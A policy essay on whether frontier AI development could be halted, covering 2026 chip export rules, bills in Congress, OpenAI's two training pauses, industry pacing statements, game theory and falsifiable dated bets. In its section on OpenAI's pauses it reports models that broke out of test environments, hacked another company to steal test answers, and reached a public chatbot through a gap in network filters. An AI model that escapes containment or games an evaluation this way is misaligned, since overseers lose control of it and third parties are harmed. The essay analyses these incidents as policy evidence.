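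If efficiency improves that fast without more computing power, a halt would depend almost entirely on limits on research, which are much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building. Researchers could test this before any treaty by training new models every year with the same amount of computing power and the best methods they knew, then measuring how quickly the results improved. Steady tenfold gains would count against the claim that AI development can be stopped, though not decisively, since a ban on research might slow them. If the gains dwindled after a year or two, a cap on computing power would look much more promising.

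### Limits that a rival imposes

The United States has already used limits on chips to restrain AI development in China. Its export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A new rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also restricts chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies.

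The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. At half speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but would need more than eight years for 10²⁶. The rule leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing for a run that the proposed agreement would ban, but far too little to match the largest American runs. It doesn't cap their total computing, because the government can grant licences and the companies can still use chips in China.

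The rule affected business almost at once. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

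This is a forecast about one company, and a longer gap between releases does not necessarily mean slower progress, since each release might be a bigger improvement. It will also be hard to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of other measures. Moonshot's rival Z.AI had planned to release a new flagship model in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The same month, it released a smaller model with a new design that the company says lets it match models about three or four times its size. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot had come close to the leading American systems in July with limited computing, amid allegations of distillation and of access to restricted chips.

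Even so, Moonshot's forecast is evidence that a government can slow AI developers from outside by controlling their chips. It counts against the idea that computing power is already too widespread for anyone to control. Suppose the chance that Moonshot slows down after the rule is 90% if AI development can be stopped and 75% if it can't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that it can be stopped would then raise that to about 23% after seeing a slowdown.

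The effect is small because the rule requires nothing of the countries and companies in the lead. The American government decided that Chinese companies should lose access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the rule alongside a commitment to promote American technology around the world. The computing power may still be used, as The Business Times also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. A halt would require the American government to tell its own companies to leave their chips idle, which would hurt the United States.

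Nobody else seems likely to force the leaders to stop. American developers depend on foreign suppliers, since a Taiwanese company makes most of their best chips with Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government has shown any wish to cut off the United States.

A limit that one government imposes on another country can also disappear when that government changes its mind. In January 2026 the same American agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had loosened its controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a case-by-case review. A cap that both countries had accepted could collapse too, but each would at least have a reason to keep it because the other was also holding back.

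### The bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress would restrain American developers. None had become law by early December 2026.

The most drastic is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some existing systems might already qualify if "broad range" is read generously, so courts or regulators would have to decide what the ban covered.

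The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, comes closest to a compute cap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would let a federal agency require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which include computing power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of three serious bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, but that would not limit what the company trains. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

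Passing the SAFE AI Act would show that Congress was willing to create a power to slow AI, but the agency might never use that power, or might accept limits so loose that no company had to change its plans. Most of the measures would begin only after 18 months, so a law passed in mid-2027 would produce little evidence before the end of 2028. Emergency orders to halt a dangerous model could come much sooner and would be useful, but the company could carry on developing other models.

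Passing the ban would be much more surprising, and better evidence that a leading country could choose to stop. But as with signing a treaty, the real test would come later, when a company had to abandon a training run it wanted to finish. The ban would also bind only one country. The proposal for the international agreement estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the chip rule slows Chinese developers, an American pause could last longer before anyone caught up. Limiting a rival might therefore make it easier for the United States to pause, if the government were willing to give up some of its lead.

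The defeat of Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would show very little about whether AI development is irreversible. Like a petition, the bill would probably fail even if AI development could be stopped. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and that Donald Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

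It may not come to a vote. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so a second attempt may have a better chance. A vote in which most members said they wanted a ban but thought it unenforceable would be stronger evidence than a lapse against the claim that AI development can be stopped, though it would still only show legislators' beliefs about what inspectors can do.

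## Whether restraint by AI companies would settle it

AI companies could stop training frontier models without waiting for a law or a treaty. In 2026 OpenAI did so briefly, and the heads of several leading companies said the industry should slow down. How much this counts against irreversibility depends on what the companies gave up and what work continued.

| Form of restraint | Example from 2026 | What carries on |
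|---|---|---|
| Withholding a release | Anthropic described Claude Mythos in April without releasing it | Training, and use of the model inside the company |
| Pausing some training | OpenAI's two-week pause, announced in August | The company's other training and research |
| Stopping frontier training at one company | OpenAI's pause in September | Frontier training at every other company |
| Stopping frontier training at all leading companies | None | Use of existing models |

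AI development would halt only if all the leading companies stopped. Withholding a model from release may not slow frontier development at all, because the company's researchers can still use it to help build the next one.

Governments sometimes force AI companies to show restraint. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with American export controls. This is fairly good evidence that a government can make a leading company withdraw a product at short notice. It is much weaker evidence that a government can stop training, because the company could continue to train models.

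### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the results they want. Right after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

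Some work was still on hold when OpenAI made the announcement, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many of the tasks involving Astra, its next major model. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. It did estimate that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Two days before the release, in *Path to Astra*, it rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety rules. Nolan says the company had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. OpenAI said that it had strengthened its safeguards, so it may well have kept the pledge. But a pledge to stop is a poor test of restraint if the company that made it can decide when it applies. OpenAI itself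 judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were enough, and it was rewriting its safety rules at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The next pause began with an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system further. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), and OpenAI planned to replace the affected run with a new one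 instead of restarting it.

The pause ended on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. The wider halt to development may have lasted about six days, as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it was decided on 25 September. OpenAI told reporters that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

An optimist can fairly say that a leading company twice paused training on its best models while competing with rivals, though no law required it to. A pessimist can reply that the company was training again within days, and that it had paused only to make further training safer. The pauses show that the company can stop training temporarily, but not that it would be willing to give up developing AI.

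The duration formula used earlier for halts, e^(0.45t), gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 for eleven days. Someone who was 20% confident that AI can be stopped should move to about 20.2%. Even this increase is too large, because the formula assumes that all the leading developers have stopped.

Treating the restart as the collapse of a halt would be a worse mistake. At the same invented rates, a halt that collapsed after eleven days would be nearly 10 times as likely if AI development were irreversible, and would lower the probability that it can be stopped from 20% to about 2.5%. But OpenAI had said in advance what it would do before resuming, so in Finke's terms the restart was a planned relaxation and should not count as a collapse.

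One company's pause mainly tests a different claim, that no company can stop while its rivals continue. September's pause refutes that claim if "stop" includes stopping for a few days. Most people who make the claim probably mean that no company can stop for long, and they would need to say how long. If they said six months, a six-month stop by OpenAI would prove them wrong, but AI development might still be unstoppable because other companies could carry on. If governments can make every company stop at once, AI development can be stopped even if no company could stop for that long while its rivals continued.

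### What the companies have promised

In a post of 4 June 2026, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. They did not commit Anthropic to doing either. The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that they wanted time for safety research and social institutions to catch up. Companies would need to verify that their rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could jump ahead in secret. On 3 June, OpenAI had argued that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI.

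August mentions a statement by more than 1,000 AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out on 28 July. Nolan lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the text and an early count of the signatures, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

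The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One signatory at OpenAI wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping", while another, Leo Gao, thought companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive.

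No joint pause followed *Pacing the Frontier* or the open letter of 2023, but only the 2023 signatories had asked for one, so *Pacing the Frontier* was not a failed attempt to stop AI. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, which is much like Clark's view in 2025 that society could not yet choose to stop. They asked for these tools, so they presumably think someone could build them. That is slight evidence that AI development can be stopped, because they know the technology well, though few of them are likely to be experts on inspections or treaties.

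On 3 September, state legislators called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties would be able to verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Such a framework could lead the labs to stop together, although "pacing" may only mean slowing down. It could also conflict with competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties. The companies might therefore need the government's permission to stop together, even if they all wanted to.

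Nine days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that the pace should be slower. The firm commitments were much narrower. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports no promise from either man to slow down by a particular amount or date. Amodei also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian ones, but that was up to governments.

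David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, welcomed the calls for a slowdown but thought the plans did not go far or fast enough. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, that the world needed "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Amodei's plan does not include a halt, so if the frontier keeps advancing through 2027, that will not show that an attempt to stop AI failed. It will also be hard to tell whether the plan slowed AI down, since nobody said how fast AI would have advanced without it.

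Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported in late September that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its models escaped from test environments. The company gave something up, but the training it considered essential presumably continued.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a form of restraint that would be easier to check. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted the whole industry to accept limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would commit not to pass a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If they all reached the limit and waited, that would be a joint stop. Better algorithms would not help a company get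 around this kind of limit, as they would with a compute cap.

The measurements would need care, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into different numbers of *tokens*, the pieces that a model reads. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the average errors per token are 1 and 0.8, so the second model looks more advanced when it isn't. Averaging the error over characters instead would remove this distortion.

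A bigger difficulty is that nobody has agreed to a limit. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman backed the idea of shared limits. But ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

### Why no company wants to stop first

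Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' problem as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. The table gives invented payoffs for two companies, with company A's first.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
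| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A therefore continues in either case, and so does B, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Knowing that B would stop would not persuade A to stop. A fine of 2 for continuing alone might, because it would reduce A's 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 A would get by stopping.

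But executives who say they would slow down if everyone else did are describing what game theorists call an *assurance game*, not a prisoner's dilemma. For them, continuing alone must already be worth less than stopping together, perhaps because a company that wins the race might still lose control of what it builds. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 2 even without a fine. Then neither company has a reason to change course alone, whether both have stopped or both are continuing.

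Whether A should stop then depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks that B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p to A on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should stop only if p is above 1/2. With more companies, each must be trusted more. Suppose a company has four rivals, and stopping pays only if all four stop. If it thinks each is 80% likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 41%, and it should continue. At 90% each, the chance is 66%, and it should stop. A modest improvement in verification could therefore lead companies that would otherwise race to stop together, even if their goals hadn't changed.

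No company would stop first in a prisoner's dilemma, or in an assurance game without enough trust. The lack of long unilateral stops is therefore weak evidence about whether a joint stop is possible. Suppose the chance of a year passing without a long unilateral stop is 97% if AI can be stopped and 99% if it cannot. After such a year, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AI can be stopped should lower that estimate only to about 19.7%.

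OpenAI did stop alone for a few days, which neither game seems to allow. It most likely paused because doing so was in its own interest. Another escape could have harmed it far more than losing eleven days of training, and a pause that short gave its rivals little chance to get ahead.

Executives' accounts of their own motives are also open to doubt. A company that promises to stop if everyone else does will not have to stop as long as somebody carries on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind the proposed pacing framework, on the "long history" of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. In the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."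 The American and Chinese governments have not used their talks to find out whether that is true.

Somebody could test these promises by drafting a contract under which each company would stop frontier training once all its leading rivals had signed and inspectors were ready. Companies in an assurance game should be willing to sign. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma might sign too, but they would break the contract unless it had penalties. If the companies refused to sign even a contract with good inspections and heavy penalties, that would be strong evidence that they won't stop voluntarily. It would be weaker evidence that AI development is irreversible, because governments might still be able to force them to stop.

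### Restraint that would count

When one company stops, the most useful thing to track is the best model from any company, not that company's own progress. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow it in August. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while the safeguards described there held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If OpenAI stopped for six months and the best models improved more slowly, its rivals had probably been racing partly to keep up with it. If rivals kept the best models improving as fast as before, a stop by one company would do almost nothing to slow AI development, and the case for a joint stop would be stronger.

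Lost revenue would show that the restraint was costly. In September OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT while it paused training, so the immediate loss was probably small, though delays to research can be expensive later. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up a year of sales of a finished model that customers wanted, or cancelling a training run after paying for the chips. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are heading for stock market listings, and investors will want to know what any long pause costs, which should make the figures easier to check.

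Outsiders would also need to confirm that training had stopped. Nearly everything known about OpenAI's pauses comes from OpenAI. The promise to admit outside evaluators may be the most useful part of the September plan for this purpose, if the evaluators can see what the company's chips are doing and are free to publish what they find. Evaluators at one company still couldn't check its competitors, so a joint stop would need evaluators at every company involved.

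A company's pause in development would be tested hardest if a competitor pulled ahead. If the company kept its pause for a year after a rival released a clearly better model, that would refute the idea that competition always forces companies to resume. But AI development as a whole would not have halted, because the rival's model would have advanced the frontier.

A joint stop by the American companies would come closer to settling the question. The proposal for an international agreement estimates that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. If that is right, the frontier would not advance for about six months, and the Chinese company would then have to either stop too or take the lead. If it took the lead and the American companies still did not resume, their restraint would be extraordinary, but AI development would continue. If it stopped too, while it had the chips and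 knowledge to go further, a halt would have begun.

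## How each side explains away contrary evidence, and how dated claims prevent it

If every leading company stopped training tomorrow, someone who thinks AI is unstoppable could call it only a delay. If a treaty to halt AI collapsed, someone who thinks people can stop AI could say that governments had never really tried. Either reply might be correct, but a person who has a reply like this for every outcome will never find out that they were wrong.

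### The argument from past inventions

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make one of the most detailed cases that AI is unstoppable. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and together they form a "tech tree". The founders think people discover this tree and have little say in its shape.

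The founders point out that inventors often reach the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain separately built jet engines in the 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Merton, the sociologist who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy", thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. The founders also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

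Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones, and AI would probably still be developed without any one company. But a halt would stop all the developers at once, and nobody was trying to stop Bell and Gray. The examples also come only from technologies that arrived. If every inventor of some device had agreed not to develop it, there would be no patents to compare.

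The other evidence comes from societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as Spain did. Barnett and colleagues add that civilisations independently developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

Drago points out that the wheel is an awkward example. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built a nearly straight causeway more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas. Europeans also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

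These cases count against the founders' boldest claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They are much weaker evidence that people can stop AI, because overlooking a technology such as the wheel does not show that a society could deliberately give one up.

In Drago's more recent examples, governments changed the direction of technology. They subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States paid for a moon landing that no ordinary market would have funded. Drago, who co-founded a company that aims to build AI for individual people, hopes developers will make systems that assist workers instead of replacing them, which they could do without halting AI development.

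### The exceptions

Barnett and colleagues know that people have restricted some technologies, and they give a different reason for setting each one aside.

They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job for nearly the same price. In their view, the true test is a technology with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to prevent it. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They could dismiss any other barrier that seems to be working as only a delay.

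Drago calls this position unfalsifiable for two reasons. A defender can always ask for more time, since Mexico did eventually get wheels. A defender can also judge a technology's importance by whether people developed it, and so conclude that anything they chose not to develop never offered a decisive advantage. Drago also objects that the essay narrows its claim partway through, from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage.

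The complaint about time is right, because no halt, however long, can disprove a claim that has no deadline. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay by a self-described technological determinist, uses the founders' own metaphor to argue against them. Water runs downhill, but much of it is in lakes and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Most of the people now arguing about superintelligence would not live to see the end of a fifty-year delay, and few of them would call such a delay a failure.

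The rest of Drago's charge is less fair. Narrowing a claim is a good response to a counterexample if the narrower claim could still be false, and this one could. Barnett and colleagues write that when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", efforts to prevent its development will fail. If people knowingly went without such a technology for thirty years, that would count against the claim. But Barnett and colleagues don't provide a way to tell which technologies qualify before the outcome is known, or say how many years without one would be enough to refute the claim.

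Researchers could collect fifty technologies that somebody tried to ban, and describe how large an advantage experts at the time expected from each one, how soon they expected it, and what substitutes they saw. Raters who had not been told how the bans turned out would use these descriptions to pick the technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. If bans failed on nearly all of those and on few of the others, Barnett and colleagues would have a real finding. Obscure cases would be more useful than famous ones like the atomic bomb, which raters would recognise and whose outcome they would already know.

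The founders' own examples would not help them much in such a study. Catholic monarchs censored printers but did not try to abolish printing. Britain banned the export of industrial machines while still using them at home. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption, which already existed, and gave up within five years. These cases show that a technology is hard to contain once somebody has it. None of them tests a halt, in which everyone would stop before building the dangerous system.

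Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, but a mixed one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975. Nine have them today, and several others could have built them but chose not to, so efforts to prevent their spread worked better than Kennedy expected. But for anyone who fears superintelligence, a treaty that limited it to nine countries would have failed completely.

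A possible new test of the irreversibility claim began in the autumn of 2026. Faisal reports in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused research on breaking codes with AI. They did so at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the American government's own. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. A government that could read everyone else's encrypted messages would quickly gain an enormous advantage that it could not obviously get any other way.

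The pause is only weeks old, however, and it may not be abstention, because the agency may want to control the technology more than to do without it. The agency reportedly asked for further work to go to a small team that coordinates with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). It is also considering a rule that would give it the first look at important results. An intelligence agency that broke a major cipher would be unlikely to tell anyone, so outsiders would find it hard to know whether the restraint had lasted.

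### Fair revisions and escapes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) thought that scientists routinely protect their theories from contrary evidence, and that they are often right to do so. He described a research programme as having a *hard core* of ideas that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by a *protective belt* of extra assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. He called an adjustment *progressive* if it predicts something new, and wanted at least some of the predictions to come true. He called an adjustment *degenerating* if it only accommodates what people already know.

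The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used this method once successfully and once unsuccessfully. Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated the unknown planet's position. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Both adjustments were reasonable because astronomers could test them by looking for a planet in a particular place.

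The founders' point about substitutes is fair by this standard, because it predicts that bans will hold where good substitutes exist and fail where they don't. The founders may not welcome its implication that general AI would become as easy to restrict as nuclear power if engineers built specialised systems that did most of the same work at nearly the same cost. By the same reasoning, Drago's assistive AI might make full automation stoppable.

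The point about cloning is weaker. It predicts that restraint would collapse if somebody found a quick way to profit from cloning, which people could in principle observe. But if the advantages may take centuries to appear, nobody alive today can count continued restraint as evidence against the theory. The reply that barriers "only delay the inevitable" makes no testable prediction, so it shields the theory from contrary evidence.

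People who think AI can be stopped can also explain away contrary evidence, often by saying that nobody has made a serious attempt. This is true in 2026, since the attempts so far have mostly been letters, vetoed bills and short pauses by one company. It would become an excuse if the United States and China signed a treaty with inspections, the treaty failed, and its supporters only then said it had been too weak to count. To prevent this, they could publish a minimum standard for a serious attempt now, including the inspections and penalties it would need.

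*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that its proposed agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". No failure can refute this claim as long as nobody implements the agreement. But the paper also warns that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. If it specified how much more efficient training would have to become before the agreement stopped working, researchers could check whether training had reached that point without waiting for a treaty.

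The drafters grant that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their supporters can fairly add that it may still appear, because governments change their minds. They would do better to predict what would change them, for example that if an AI system caused an accident that killed more than a thousand people, the American or Chinese government would suspend frontier training within a year. If such an accident happened and neither government did so, the supporters should become less confident. Without such a prediction, "the will may appear" is as impossible to refute as "it will only delay the inevitable".

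Lakatos never said how long scientists may reasonably keep a degenerating programme, because he thought a programme could recover after many bad years. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit doesn't rule anything out. This is a serious problem for Lakatos's philosophy, but people arguing about AI can avoid it by choosing their own time limits.

### A similar charge about a different claim

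The founders of Mechanize have also accused others of making unfalsifiable claims. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), published seven weeks after their essay on inevitability, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for failing to "present a testable theory that can be falsified with data". Someone else posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the three founders wrote it.

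They dispute the claim that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They complain that the theory makes no clear predictions about today's systems, and that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new model only after seeing how it behaves. One commenter answered that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence from weaker ones proves little. This dispute is about whether superintelligence would be deadly, which is a separate question from whether people could stop its development.

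The founders object to a theory "that only ever explains data after the fact", but their own October essay explained telephones, jet engines and cloning after the fact and gave no date for the full automation of work. Barnett had been more specific in an article earlier that year, which Drago quotes. He gave about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years. That forecast concerns the effects of automation, but it shows that he could attach a date and a probability to a claim about AI.

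### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people behave when their forecasts fail. From the mid-1980s to 2003 he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. He described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

In part of the study, experts stated beforehand how confident they were in their own view of a situation. They also estimated how probable each outcome would be if their view was correct, and if the main rival view was correct. These two estimates give a likelihood ratio for each outcome. Tetlock went back to the experts once the outcome was known.

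Experts whose forecasts came true became more confident, roughly as they should have, but those whose forecasts failed changed their minds too little. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea *hedgehogs*, and people who draw on many smaller ideas *foxes*. After a failed forecast, foxes changed their views by about three-fifths of the amount their own earlier answers required, and hedgehogs by only about a fifth.

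They had many ways of explaining why. Some said that they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that hardliners nearly took control in the coup of August 1991. Those who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum in Quebec, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that only their timing was wrong, or that they had made the right mistake, because it is better to overestimate an enemy than underestimate one.

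Tetlock accepted that some of these defences might be correct. Quebec, for example, did come close to voting for separation. But experts used the defences mainly when they had been wrong, which suggested bias. Hardly anyone whose forecast had succeeded volunteered that they had almost been wrong, or that only a shock had made them right.

Both sides of the argument about AI will be able to use all these defences. After a five-year halt, a believer in irreversibility could say that one defection would have ended it, or that it would collapse next year. After a failed treaty, a believer in stoppability could say that it would have held but for an election. Tetlock's method suggests a partial remedy: writing down the likelihoods before the outcome is known. His hedgehogs did this and still did not change their minds enough, so it helps if somebody else keeps the record.

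### Six claims that could lose

A *dated claim* names an outcome, a deadline and how the result will be judged. It should also include what the person making it will concede if it fails, since people who lose a bet often deny that it mattered. The table gives three dated versions of each claim. The last row is one bet that both sides could accept, each predicting the opposite result.

| Side | Prediction | Deadline | Judge | What the holder concedes if wrong |
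|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | There will not have been a halt lasting the previous five years | 31 December 2035 | A panel of three: one member chosen by each side, who together choose the third | People could stop frontier AI for years, and this was already true in 2026 |
| Irreversibility | Somebody will match the best public model of December 2026 with a training run below 10²² FLOP | 31 December 2030 | Epoch AI, or another group that both sides trust to estimate training compute | Better algorithms have not yet made a compute cap useless |
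| Stoppability | Inspectors will find a hidden training run above 10²⁴ FLOP in at least nine of ten trials | 31 December 2029 | The engineers who hid the runs, with outside observers | Nobody can yet verify a halt, so a treaty could not now stop AI |
| Stoppability | The American or Chinese government will have made one of its own leading developers abandon a planned frontier training run | 31 December 2030 | Reports by two news agencies named in advance | "The will may still appear" needs a new date and a new reason |
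| Both | If an American–Chinese halt with inspections begins by the end of 2030, it will break within three years (irreversibility) or hold for three years (stoppability) | Three years after it begins | The same panel of three | The loser revises their confidence by an amount written down at the start |

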